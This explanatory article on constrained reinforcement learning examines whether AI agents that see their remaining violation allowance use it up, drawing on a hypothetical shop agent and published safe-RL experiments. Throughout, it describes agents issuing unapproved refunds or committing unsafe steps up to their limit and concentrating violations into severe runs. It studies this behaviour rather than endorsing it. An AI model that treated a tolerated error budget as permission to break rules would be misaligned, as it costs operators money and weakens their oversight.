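# Whether agents that know their remaining violation allowance learn to spend it

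## What a violation allowance is and what counts as spending it

A violation allowance is the total amount of rule-breaking, error or unsafe behavior that an agent is allowed in a period before a consequence follows. The agent can be a person, a firm or software. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect reward, have worked with such allowances for decades. More recently, some have proposed them for language model agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending payments or editing files. Some agents can see how much of their allowance remains, and it is an open question whether this leads them to use it up.

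A hypothetical shop uses a customer service agent built on a language model. Refunds over $50 need a manager's approval, but the shop expects occasional mistakes, so it tolerates up to five unapproved refunds a week. A manager counts them every Sunday evening, and more than five trigger a review of the agent. On Wednesday, the agent's instructions include the line "3 left". The worry is that the agent will see no reason not to give three more unapproved refunds.

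### The allowance in mathematical terms

The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. *Reward* is the number that training increases, here perhaps one point for every complaint settled. *Cost* is a separate number for whatever the operator wants to limit. Here it is 1 for each unapproved refund and 0 for everything else. The allowance, usually written d, is 5.

The *remaining allowance* is d minus the cost so far. By Wednesday the agent has given two unapproved refunds, so its remaining allowance is 5 − 2 = 3. Its *allowance use*, the cost so far divided by d, is 2/5, or 40%.

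Together these make up a constrained Markov decision process, or *constrained MDP*: a model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent maximises reward while a separate cost stays under a limit. The problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs, and a run here is one week. (Many papers also give less weight to rewards and costs that come late in a run. The shop's refunds all count the same.) Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven common ways of writing a safety limit and describe this one as among the most popular.

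The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robots and obstacle courses, uses a self-driving car to explain why cost should be kept separate from reward. The car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. OpenAI prefers to pick an acceptable collision rate and let training adjust the fine until the car meets it, which is the idea behind Lagrangian methods.

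### What the agent may know

An agent can "know" its allowance in at least three senses, and studies differ in which one they test.

- The limit only shaped training. The car behaves as if it had a collision limit, because the fine rose until collisions were rare, but no figure for the limit reaches it while it drives.
- Someone states the total. The shop writes "at most five unapproved refunds a week" into the instructions and the agent has to keep its own count.
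- Someone shows a running balance. The line "3 left" changes to "2 left" after the next unapproved refund.

Recent research often gives agents a running balance. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives a simulated robot's controller the fraction of its safety budget that remains, which starts at 1 and falls as costs accumulate. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy a figure for the cost still to come, which starts each episode at a budget the user picks. For language models, the balance can be ordinary text. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) includes both the total budget and the amount left in what the agent reads at every turn.

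If an agent already knows its total allowance, how much it learns from seeing the remaining balance depends on its memory. A typical reinforcement learning policy chooses its actions from the present situation alone, so without the balance it can't tell whether it has used none of its allowance or nearly all of it, and it acts the same way in either case. A language model with the whole week's transcript could work out the balance itself, so showing it "3 left" mostly saves effort and draws attention to the number. Results from one kind of agent may therefore be weak evidence about the other, even when both are shown the balance.

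### Three outcomes that "spending it" confuses

If the agent spends its allowance, that might mean its allowance use goes up. It might also mean more *overshoot*, which is cost beyond the allowance, and which needs two figures: how often it happens and by how much. Or the violations might simply move to a different part of the week. These can come apart completely. Here are four invented weeks for two agents with an allowance of five:

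| | Unapproved refunds per week | Average allowance use | Weeks over the limit | Excess in those weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance hidden | 1, 2, 8, 1 | 60% | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| Balance shown | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0 of 4 | none |

The agent that sees its balance gives 20 unapproved refunds, compared with 12 for the agent that doesn't, but it never exceeds the weekly limit of five. Disclosure has therefore failed if the aim is to reduce the total, but succeeded if the aim is to prevent a bad week. The reverse can also happen. An agent whose weekly refunds change from 4, 4, 4, 4 to 0, 0, 7, 1 has halved its use of the allowance, from 80% to 40%, but now exceeds the limit once, by two.

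Two agents that are each allowed five unapproved refunds a week can differ in when they give them. One might give a refund each day from Monday to Friday, while the other gives all five on Friday. Both use 100% of the allowance without exceeding it, so a study that records only weekly totals would find no difference. The timing could still matter to the shop, for example if nobody checks refunds on a Friday afternoon.

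So it matters which figures a study reports. Lamb and colleagues give the share of runs that finish within budget and the average excess among runs that exceed it. Much of the safe reinforcement learning literature reports less detail. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common benchmark rule, under which a policy counts as safe if its cost divided by the limit, averaged over test runs, is at most 1. Both agents in the table would pass this test, including the one with eight unapproved refunds in a week.

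Using most of an allowance is not always bad, either. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, they and the product developers "aim to spend the error budget getting maximum feature velocity". They do this because, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*, extra reliability past a certain point slows down new features and users typically don't notice it. For those teams 5, 5, 5, 5 is a good month, whereas the shop would have preferred zero and set its allowance at five only because it expected mistakes.

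### The comparison that isolates knowledge

To isolate the effect of knowing about the allowance, the shop needs to compare two agents that have the same limit, enforced equally, and tell only one of them about it. The other agent works under *silent enforcement*. If the shop instead compared an agent that sees its allowance with an agent that has none, it couldn't separate the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of the limit itself, which can change results without the agent's knowledge, for instance by cutting a run short.

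In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents that were told their token cap with agents that were not (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). They added an unrelated sentence to some of the untold agents' prompts to separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of extra text. Sootla and colleagues made a similar comparison with their simulated controllers by removing the remaining safety budget from the controller's inputs while keeping the penalty for running out.

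These two designs test somewhat different things. Sootla and colleagues also trained a controller without the balance, so the difference between the two versions reflects what a controller learns to do with it during training. Nabi and colleagues changed only the text given to models that were already trained. Telling those models their limit could have no effect, even if the same information had a large effect on an agent trained with it.

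Enforcing the limit equally can also reveal it to the untold agent. If the shop's payment system refused the sixth refund with an error message, the agent would learn about the limit from that first refusal. The Sunday count avoids this, as long as the agent never learns of the count.

### Violation allowances and resource budgets

Most experiments that tell a language model about a limit use a *resource budget*, which caps the use of something harmless in itself, such as tokens, tool calls or money.

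Allowances for harm exist for language model agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives a multi-step workflow a budget for cumulative safety cost. Before each step, the system compares an estimate of tail risk (how bad the worst cases could be) with the remaining budget. If the risk is lower, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops. If the risk is higher, the system draws a different action and checks again.

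*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that share a risk limit of $250,000 for a trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. A trusted program outside the agents sets the charge for each purchase and keeps the balance. The charge is the loss that could remain after any recovery, such as a cancellation or refund. Although the limit is in dollars, it is a violation allowance rather than a resource budget because it caps unrecoverable loss, not the money spent.

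Evidence on resource budgets partly applies to violation allowances, because both require an agent to read a balance, keep track of it over many steps and decide what is worth spending it on now. If a model cannot do this with a budget of tool calls, there is little reason to expect it to do so with an allowance of unapproved refunds.

An agent's reasons for using tokens differ from its reasons for breaking rules, though. It cannot do anything without using tokens, so a rise in token use under a bigger budget may only show that the task needed more of them. The refund agent could get through most weeks with no violations. It may also have some trained reluctance to break rules, and a stated allowance could weaken that reluctance by making a violation look permitted. Experiments with token budgets cannot test this, because agents have no such reluctance to use tokens.

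Allowances also differ in how easily an agent can track what it has spent. Nabi and colleagues note that agents cannot reliably estimate their own token consumption but can count their remaining rounds exactly, so disclosing a limit on rounds might help where disclosing a token limit does not. An agent can also count unapproved refunds exactly, but an estimated risk of loss is at least as hard to track as token use.

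### Limits on the average, on every run and on the excess

"Five a week" can be three different rules, and what "3 left" means depends on which one the operator has in mind.

An *expected-cost limit*, like the one in the constrained MDP above, applies only to the average over many runs. If the refund agent alternates between weeks of 0 and weeks of 10, its average is five and it complies. Strictly speaking, it is then wrong to show the agent "3 left", because quiet weeks can make up for a bad one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that single actions can be unsafe while the average stays within budget. It addresses this by turning the remaining budget into a threshold that each action must meet.

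Sootla and colleagues trained controllers to balance a double pendulum under a limit on the average violation across runs. The standard methods learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average stayed within the limit, but some runs went well over it.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent in language models "safety compensation". In its scoring, a response is safe if its cost is zero or less. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues also tested a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training it further against the average did not make it safer.

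An *every-run limit* must hold in every run. The survey by Wachi and colleagues expresses it as a probability of 1 that total cost stays within the threshold. If the limit is 5 unapproved refunds a week, two weeks with 5 each comply, but a week with 4 followed by a week with 6 does not, although the average is the same. Here "3 left" literally means that a fourth unapproved refund before Sunday would break the rule.

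An *excess-cost limit* caps the expected amount by which runs exceed the allowance:

E[max(total cost − d, 0)] ≤ e

where e is the average excess the operator will put up with. Say the shop sets e at half a refund a week. Weeks of 4 and 6 have excesses of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so they comply. Weeks of 0 and 10 have an average excess of 2.5 and fail. The idea is an old one in control theory, where *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) gives its established name, "integrated chance constraints". Peng and colleagues use the same device to stop safe responses from paying for unsafe ones. They push the average excess towards zero, and at exactly zero the rule becomes an every-run limit.

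An excess-cost limit counts only the cost above the allowance. A week with no unapproved refunds and a week with five both have an excess of zero, so the limit itself gives the agent no reason to stop before the fifth.

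## Why maximising reward under a limit tends to use the limit up

An agent that maximises reward will keep breaking a rule as long as another violation earns it more reward and the limit leaves room. This happens under both the expected-cost limit in a standard constrained MDP and an excess-cost limit, even if the agent doesn't know how much of its allowance is left.

Suppose that this week the shop's refund agent could skip the manager's approval on five complaints. These shortcuts would earn it 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 extra points, and each counts as one violation. The most it can earn depends on its allowance:

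| Allowance | Shortcuts taken | Extra points | Gain from one more unit of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

With an allowance of 3, the agent takes the three most valuable shortcuts and its allowance use is 100%. With an allowance of 5 it takes four, because the last one earns nothing. (Strictly speaking, it is indifferent to the last one, so it might take that too.)

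### The price of one more violation

The *shadow price* of an allowance is the extra reward that one more unit of it would bring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best achievable value improves when the constraint is relaxed, and gives the example of minimising x² while keeping x at 1 or more. The best value is 1 and the shadow price is 2. Lowering the limit on x to 0.99 reduces the best value to 0.9801, an improvement of about 2 × 0.01.

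Violations come in whole numbers, so the refund agent's shadow price is a range. Raising its allowance from 3 to 4 would gain it 1 point and lowering it to 2 would lose it 3 points, so any value between 1 and 3 is a valid shadow price.

The standard way to bring this price into the problem is the *Lagrangian*, which subtracts a charge for cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

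Here π is the policy and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. We choose π to maximise L and λ to minimise it.

This reproduces the original problem because of how L changes with λ when the policy is fixed. If the policy's average cost is above d, raising λ always lowers L, so policies over the limit get very low scores. If its cost is below d, L is smallest when λ is zero, which leaves only the reward. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts a ceiling on λ, so the λ that minimises L is zero when cost is below d, the maximum when cost is above d, and any allowed value when the two are equal.

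If λ is fixed instead, the term λ × d is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises reward minus λ per violation, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes. With a penalty of 2 points per violation, the refund agent takes the shortcuts worth 10, 6 and 3. It would take the same shortcuts with an allowance of 3 violations, although that allowance appears nowhere in its reward.

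### Either the limit is fully used or its price is zero

Let π\* be the best policy that respects the limit and λ\* the charge that solves the problem above. Write D for the highest value of L that any policy can reach at that charge. Then, with reward and cost being the averages under π\*,

D ≥ reward + λ\* × (d − cost) ≥ reward

The first inequality holds because D is the maximum over all policies, including π\*. The second holds because λ\* is not negative and π\* stays within the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this chain in one of its proofs.

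Under a mild condition, the two ends of the chain are equal. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) states the condition, named after Slater, as the existence of some policy that meets the limit with room to spare. The shop has one: an agent that asks for approval every time. If the ends are equal, the middle must equal them too, which leaves

λ\* × (d − cost) = 0

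A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so for an optimal agent, either the average cost equals d and the agent uses its full allowance, or the shadow price is zero and more allowance would be worthless to it. This result is called *complementary slackness*. In the table, the agent uses all of an allowance of 3, where the shadow price is positive, but only part of an allowance of 5, where the shadow price is zero.

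### How training finds the limit

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so Lagrangian training adjusts it along the way. After measuring the policy's average cost, it sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The charge goes up when cost exceeds d and down when cost is below it.

Suppose the five shortcuts come with an allowance of 3 and a step size of 0.4. If λ starts at 0, the agent takes four shortcuts, one too many, so λ rises to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2. At 1.2, λ exceeds the gain from the 1-point shortcut, so the agent drops it. If λ starts at 4, the agent takes only two shortcuts, so λ falls to 3.6, 3.2 and then 2.8. At 2.8, λ is less than the gain from the 3-point shortcut, so the agent takes it too. Both runs end at three violations, where λ stops changing.

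If violations earn reward, an agent that starts out safer than the limit requires will be trained to violate more. Training lowers the penalty on violations, λ, until the remaining shortcuts are worth taking or the penalty reaches zero. Because λ can't go below zero, the penalty never becomes a bonus for violating.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole process as a feedback controller that regulates cost, as a thermostat regulates temperature. Like a badly tuned thermostat, it can oscillate, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the policy and λ each reacting to changes in the other.

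None of this requires the policy to receive λ, d or its remaining allowance as input. Sootla and colleagues consider it a weakness of the usual Lagrangian set-up that an agent's actions don't depend on the safety constraint, as intuitively they should. High allowance use is poor evidence that an agent knows its allowance, because training can produce it in an agent that has never been shown a limit. This is why the comparison with silent enforcement matters.

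### Where trained agents settle

The first large test of these methods was the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots on 18 tasks, such as driving to a goal through a field of hazards. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. A step with any unsafe contact counted as one violation, and the limit was an average of 25 violations per run.

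Each method's score measures how far its average cost exceeded 25, on a scale where an ordinary agent with no limit (trained with PPO, a common algorithm) scores 1. The two Lagrangian methods scored 0.026 and 0.018, so they removed nearly all of the excess. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, scored 0.593. Removing the excess reduced the Lagrangian agents' reward to 24% and 33% of what the PPO agent earned.

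This score shows that the agents mostly kept to the limit, but not how much of it they used, because it counts only cost above 25. An agent that settles at a cost of 24 and one that settles at 3 both score zero.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also used a limit of 25 and found that cost stayed close to it in most of the settings tested for two Lagrangian methods and one other. PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit when trained with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it, as one would expect if agents take the most valuable violations first.

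There were exceptions, and complementary slackness explains some of them. On two tasks, making a humanoid walk under a low ceiling and making a two-legged robot step around hazards, PPO stayed within the limit at the easiest level even without a constraint, so the limit had a shadow price of zero. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) report a similar result for tasks that limit a robot's speed. On most of these tasks, changing the cost budget barely changed the reward, and on two, their agent beat the competing methods while incurring almost no cost.

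Other exceptions look more like imperfect training. On two tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that a Lagrangian version of a different algorithm, SAC, settled at costs of only 5.4 and 0.4. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowance on the same tasks and earned more reward, so the SAC agents had left useful allowance unspent. The theory describes the optimal policy, and training may stop well short of it.

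### Cautious runs can offset severe ones

Under an expected-cost limit, an agent that uses the limit up can do something worse than commit five violations every week. Suppose a customer has four disputed orders and will be fully satisfied only if the agent refunds all four. The first unapproved refund earns the agent 1 point, the second 3, the third 6 and the fourth 10, for a total of 20. A similar customer turns up each week, and the limit is an average of one violation a week.

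If the agent gives one unapproved refund every week, it earns 1 point a week. If it gives none for three weeks and four in the fourth, it still averages one a week but earns 20 points over the four weeks, or 5 a week. The second policy is therefore better by the agent's objective. The larger the reward for committing many violations at once, the rarer and more severe the weeks with violations can be.

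Moghimi and Ávila Pires make this their main complaint about constrained MDPs: an optimal policy may mix infrequent catastrophes with frequent excessive caution. Their results on a simulated driving task show how wide the spread can be. One of their agents was trained with an ordinary expected-cost limit of 25 and could not see its balance. Its average cost was 19.2, comfortably within the limit. But 29% of its runs went over, and those runs averaged 48.1. The other 71% must then have averaged about 7. (Some of this spread could be luck in where the hazards lay, rather than a policy that had learned to trade one run against another.)

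They also compared two agents that could both see their balance and differed only in the kind of limit. With an expected-cost limit, the average cost was 24.4 and 36% of runs went over 25. With an excess-cost limit, the average cost was 11.0 and 9% of runs went over 25. The reward was almost the same (33.3, compared with 34.0 under the expected-cost limit).

In the second result, the agent used less than half of its allowance on average, even though an excess-cost limit doesn't penalise costs below 25. When outcomes are partly random, an agent has to aim below the limit to avoid exceeding it by accident. The prediction of full use is therefore strongest for limits on average cost, where a run at 40 is allowed if other runs are low enough to keep the average within the limit.

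A limit that applies to every run would prevent an agent from going over in one run and making up for it in another. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) choose this kind of limit in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* because they think it describes real situations better.

### Charging for every violation

Minimising violations is a different objective from maximising reward while keeping violations under d. An agent that minimised violations would take none of the five shortcuts, whatever its allowance, but a reward-maximising agent takes as many as raise its reward and fit within the limit. If the shop wants violations minimised but tells the agent to maximise reward under d, an agent that uses its full allowance is correctly solving the problem it was given.

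The shop could keep the limit and also subtract a fixed charge for every violation, including those within the allowance:

maximise E[total reward] − k × E[total cost] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

With k = 4, the five shortcuts are worth 6, 2, −1, −3 and −4 points. The agent takes two whether its allowance is 2, 3, 5 or 300. Beyond 2 the shadow price is zero, so this agent has no use for the remaining allowance reported in a message like "3 left".

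The main difficulty is choosing the penalty, k. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on fixed penalties when a requirement is non-negotiable, because a penalty sets a trade-off without controlling the resulting level. In one example, where half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that gave roughly the right level. Keeping the limit alongside the penalty removes much of this problem, because the limit still applies if the penalty is too low. But Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe.

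A charge also does less to prevent severe runs than one might hope. Four refunds to the customer with four disputed orders earn 20 points, and a charge of 4 points each takes away 16, so the agent still gains by giving all four every fourth week. At any charge above 5 points it gives none, and no charge makes it settle on one or two. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a small mathematical problem, where every charge except one leads to either the largest possible violation or none. To prevent severe weeks without giving up every unapproved refund, the shop has to change the kind of limit.

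### When full use is what the designer wants

Many designers would not see using up the limit as a problem. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system "meaningfully or usefully safer". The limit should be set at that point. An agent that stops well short of it gives up reward for no useful gain in safety, and Tomilin and colleagues accordingly describe some policies that underuse their safety budget as overly conservative.

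Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits improve accountability, because anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty for violations also relaxes the requirement, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. They treat a constraint as something to satisfy and don't count reducing violations further below the limit as an improvement.

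This is convincing where harm levels off, as with Google's error budget. It is much less convincing for the refund agent, whose fifth unapproved refund may lose the shop as much money as its first. Safety Gym is more like the shop, because each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, whether it is the robot's second or its twenty-fourth. Ray and colleagues seem to accept this. Among agents that meet the limit and earn equal reward, they prefer the one with the lower average cost over training, because fewer unsafe things happened.

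## What reinforcement learning experiments show when the agent can see its balance

Training alone can bring an agent close to its limit, so testing the effect of knowing the balance requires experiments that show the agent its balance and change nothing else. Reinforcement learning researchers have run a few, mostly as side checks on new training methods, and the results depend heavily on the kind of limit.

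### How an agent gets to see its balance

Researchers usually show an agent its balance through *state augmentation*. They add the remaining allowance, z, to the observation, which is the list of numbers from which the policy picks an action. A simulated car's observation might hold its speed, its heading and now its balance. The balance starts at the allowance, d, and after each step it becomes

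z′ = (z − cost) / γ

Here γ is the discount factor for costs, a number no greater than 1. When γ is 1, the formula is ordinary subtraction, as in the refund agent's count. When γ is below 1, later costs count for less, so the same allowance covers more of them. With γ = 0.99, for example, a cost counts 1% less than it would have one step earlier, and an unspent balance of 5 grows to about 5.05 in one step.

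The new balance depends only on the old one and the latest cost, so a policy with no memory can use it. Sootla and colleagues add the balance in a wrapper around the simulated environment, which leaves the training algorithm unchanged.

Plain subtraction seems to work better than discounting. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested both on six tasks that penalise a simulated robot for moving too fast, with an allowance of 25. On five of the tasks, the average violation total was between 21.7 and 25.6 with plain subtraction and between 57 and 274 with discounting. The balance can be badly misleading when it is in different units from the limit, since the benchmark counts every violation in full, but discounting at γ = 0.99 turns an unspent balance of 25 into about 68 after 100 steps.

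### Why the best action can depend on the balance

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give the example of a robot that has to get through a hazard to reach its goal. Every moment in the hazard counts toward a limit. Two routes to the goal cross on the way. Both stay within the limit, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed it. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever way it came, so it also needs its balance to choose an exit that keeps it within the limit.

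Suppose the limit is 10 and half of all runs start on each route. One route costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it. The other costs 2 before and 8 after. The exit that costs 8 is quicker and earns more reward. The robot's best policy then depends on the kind of limit:

| | Balance hidden | Balance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Every run may cost at most 10 | Always take the slow exit. Runs cost 4 or 10, and the average is 7. | Take the quick exit whenever 8 is left. Every run costs 10. |
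| Runs may average at most 10 | Toss a coin at the crossing. Runs cost 4, 10, 10 or 16, and the average is 10. | Every run can cost 10, for the same average reward as the coin toss. |

When the limit applies to every run, showing the robot its balance raises its allowance use from 70% to 100%, and the robot never exceeds the limit with or without the balance shown. When the limit applies to expected cost, showing the balance changes neither the average cost nor the reward. The robot could use the balance to avoid the runs with a cost of 16, but it gains nothing by doing so.

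Moghimi and Ávila Pires make a similar point with a simpler problem. An agent can keep collecting points or stop, and its total may average at most 1. If it can't see its balance, its best policy is to toss a nearly fair coin before each point to decide whether to continue. About half of its runs end with no points, and about a quarter end with two or more. An agent that sees its balance could take exactly one point every time, but under an expected-cost limit this is no better than the coin toss.

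In theory, the balance should matter most when the limit applies to every run or to the excess. But training may not find the right way to randomize in practice, and Sootla and colleagues argue that the balance is often crucial under average limits too.

### Hiding the balance from a pendulum controller

Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, is the closest test of the every-run case. It enforces the limit through the reward. While a controller's balance is zero or more, it is scored only on its task. Once the balance is negative, every further step brings a large fixed penalty. Sootla and colleagues trained a controller to balance a double pendulum with an allowance of 40 and a penalty of 200 per step, where an ordinary step lowers the reward by between 0 and 1. They then removed the penalty and the balance, one at a time.

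When the controller could see its balance but had no penalty, it behaved much like one trained with no limit. Without the balance, it incurred much lower safety costs and did significantly worse at the task. Sootla and colleagues suggest that it "hedges its bets" by leaving some of the allowance unused, as the crossing robot does when it always takes the slow exit. In this experiment, seeing the balance led the agent to use more of its allowance, which improved its performance.

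On another task, swinging a pendulum up from a hanging position, hiding the balance made little difference. Sootla and colleagues explain that every test run started from nearly the same position, so the runs unfolded alike, with about the same balance at any given moment. Seeing the balance adds little information when the controller could almost predict it. They warn that the effect of showing the balance "may be easily overlooked" for this reason.

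### Five agents on one navigation task

Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer a more detailed comparison. In their CarGoal1 task, a simulated car drives to a goal through a field of hazards, with an allowance of 25. They trained agents that differed in the kind of limit, in whether they could see their balance, and in whether they had practised with one starting allowance or with many between 0 and 30. Some of these agents appeared earlier as examples of how widely costs can spread around an average. Here is the whole set (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals across five training runs):

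| Kind of limit | Balance | Allowances in training | Reward | Average cost | Runs over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | Hidden | One | 36.7 ± 0.3 | 19.2 ± 5.8 | 29% |
| Expected-cost | Visible | One | 36.8 ± 0.4 | 21.1 ± 6.5 | 33% |
| Expected-cost | Visible | Many | 34.0 ± 0.9 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 36% |
| Excess-cost | Visible | One | 30.1 ± 2.6 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Excess-cost | Visible | Many | 33.3 ± 0.9 | 11.0 ± 1.9 | 9% |

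Only the top two rows isolate the effect of seeing the balance. Cost rises from 19.2 to 21.1 when the agent can see it, and more runs go over the limit. This seems to be weak evidence that agents spend the allowance they can see, because each cost figure is uncertain by about 6 and the difference could easily be luck. Reward is practically identical.

Practising with many allowances had a larger effect under the excess-cost limit. Both agents saw a balance that started at 25 and counted down, but the agent that had always practised with 25 used 12% of its allowance, while the one that had practised with random starting allowances used 44%. Moghimi and Ávila Pires credit the second agent's more varied experience. An agent that always starts at 25 and learns to avoid hazards will rarely see a balance of 3, so it has little chance to learn how much it can still safely do at that point.

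Moghimi and Ávila Pires did not train an agent with an excess-cost limit and a hidden balance, so the table has no row for one. This gap is unfortunate, since the crossing example suggests that seeing the balance matters most under that kind of limit. The nearest substitute is the double pendulum controller, which had a different limit, task and training method.

### The same comparison on 16 tasks

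CarGoal1 is one of 16 navigation tasks in the same study, and it turns out not to be typical. This is how often each change raised or lowered average cost, with an allowance of 25:

| Change | Tasks where cost rose | Tasks where cost fell |
|---|---|---|
| Show the balance (expected-cost limit) | 5 | 11 |
| Train on many allowances instead of one (expected-cost limit) | 11 | 5 |
| Train on many allowances instead of one (excess-cost limit) | 16 | 0 |
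| Replace the expected-cost limit with an excess-cost limit (one allowance) | 0 | 16 |
| Replace the expected-cost limit with an excess-cost limit (many allowances) | 0 | 16 |

Showing the agent its balance lowered average cost on 11 of the 16 tasks and raised it on five, the opposite direction from the CarGoal1 result. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the confidence intervals with and without the balance overlap on every task, and 16 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time. The share of runs over the limit showed no pattern, rising on eight tasks, falling on seven and staying the same on one.

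This is roughly what the theory predicts for an expected-cost limit, where seeing the balance should not change the average. Seeing it could still have helped the agents avoid severe runs, but they had no reason to use it that way. On CarGoal1, the runs that exceeded the limit were slightly worse with the balance visible, averaging 53.6 rather than 48.1.

The kind of limit had a far more consistent effect. The agents under an excess-cost limit could all see their balance, and each had a lower average cost than its counterpart under an expected-cost limit. So an agent that knows its remaining allowance does not necessarily spend more of it than one that doesn't, and may spend much less if the limit also discourages high-cost runs.

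### Spending an allowance that earns nothing

If violations earn an agent nothing, one might expect it to leave its allowance alone. On some tasks it did. On others it used nearly all of it anyway. The table shows a single type of agent, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained on many allowances under an excess-cost limit. (Rewards are on a different scale for each task.)

| Task | Reward, allowance 0 | Reward, allowance 25 | Average cost, allowance 25 |
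|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.2 ± 1.7 | 33.3 ± 0.9 | 11.0 |
| PointCircle2 | 42.4 ± 0.3 | 43.1 ± 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,256 ± 198 | 6,362 ± 206 | 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,027 ± 19 | 3,054 ± 11 | 25.3 |
| Ant | 3,290 ± 105 | 3,089 ± 247 | 24.8 |
| Walker2d | 3,057 ± 45 | 2,995 ± 121 | 25.6 |

The larger allowance clearly raised reward only on CarGoal1. On PointCircle2 and Humanoid, the agents gained little from it and used a fifth or less, as expected when an allowance is useless. But on Ant and Walker2d, where the agents have to walk without exceeding a speed limit, they used almost exactly 25 and earned no more, and if anything less, than with an allowance of zero.

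On Ant and Walker2d, the same method beat its rivals with almost no violations. Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of four allowances for each task after training, and for these two tasks the best was zero. The low number of violations therefore came from the choice of allowance rather than from any restraint by the agent.

On the speed-limit tasks, the researchers saw that agents tended to use up their allowance early by moving at unsafe speeds, and then slowed down. They suspect that the fast start and later change of pace made the robots less stable, which could explain the lower rewards.

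This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents spending an allowance to no purpose, and it is tempting to blame the visible balance. The HalfCheetah results point to the limit instead. Under an expected-cost limit of 25, agents trained on one allowance had an average cost of 0.0 with the balance hidden and 0.3 with it visible. Under an excess-cost limit, the corresponding agent with a visible balance had a cost of 25.3. An excess-cost limit leaves the first 25 violations free of charge, so even a tiny expected gain could be enough to make an agent commit them. (On the other speed-limit tasks, costs under the expected-cost limit varied too much between training runs for a useful comparison.)

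If violations earn no reward and incur no penalty, as with the refund agent's fifth shortcut, whether an agent uses its allowance may depend on chance events in training.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained agents with a separate allowance for each type of violation. In CarGoal2, a car pays for entering hazards, for touching vases and for making vases move. They raised one allowance from 0 to 25 and left the other two at 0:

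- For hazards, the average cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89.
- For moving vases, it rose from 1.67 to 5.16.
- For touching vases, it went from 0.34 to 0.38.

Contact with vases is rare in this task, and the agent did not seek out more of it when the allowance grew. Raising the hazard and moving-vase allowances together had a much larger effect, increasing reward from −0.33 to 13.30, compared with 2.36 and 6.58 when only one of the two was raised. Perhaps a useful shortcut often breaks both rules at once, so an allowance for one type of violation is much less useful without an allowance for the other.

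### Giving a trained policy a new allowance

An operator who writes "at most five unapproved refunds a week" into a prompt is setting an allowance for an agent that has finished training. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a policy that takes its allowance as an input. Researchers can change the allowance after training and measure whether violations rise or fall with it.

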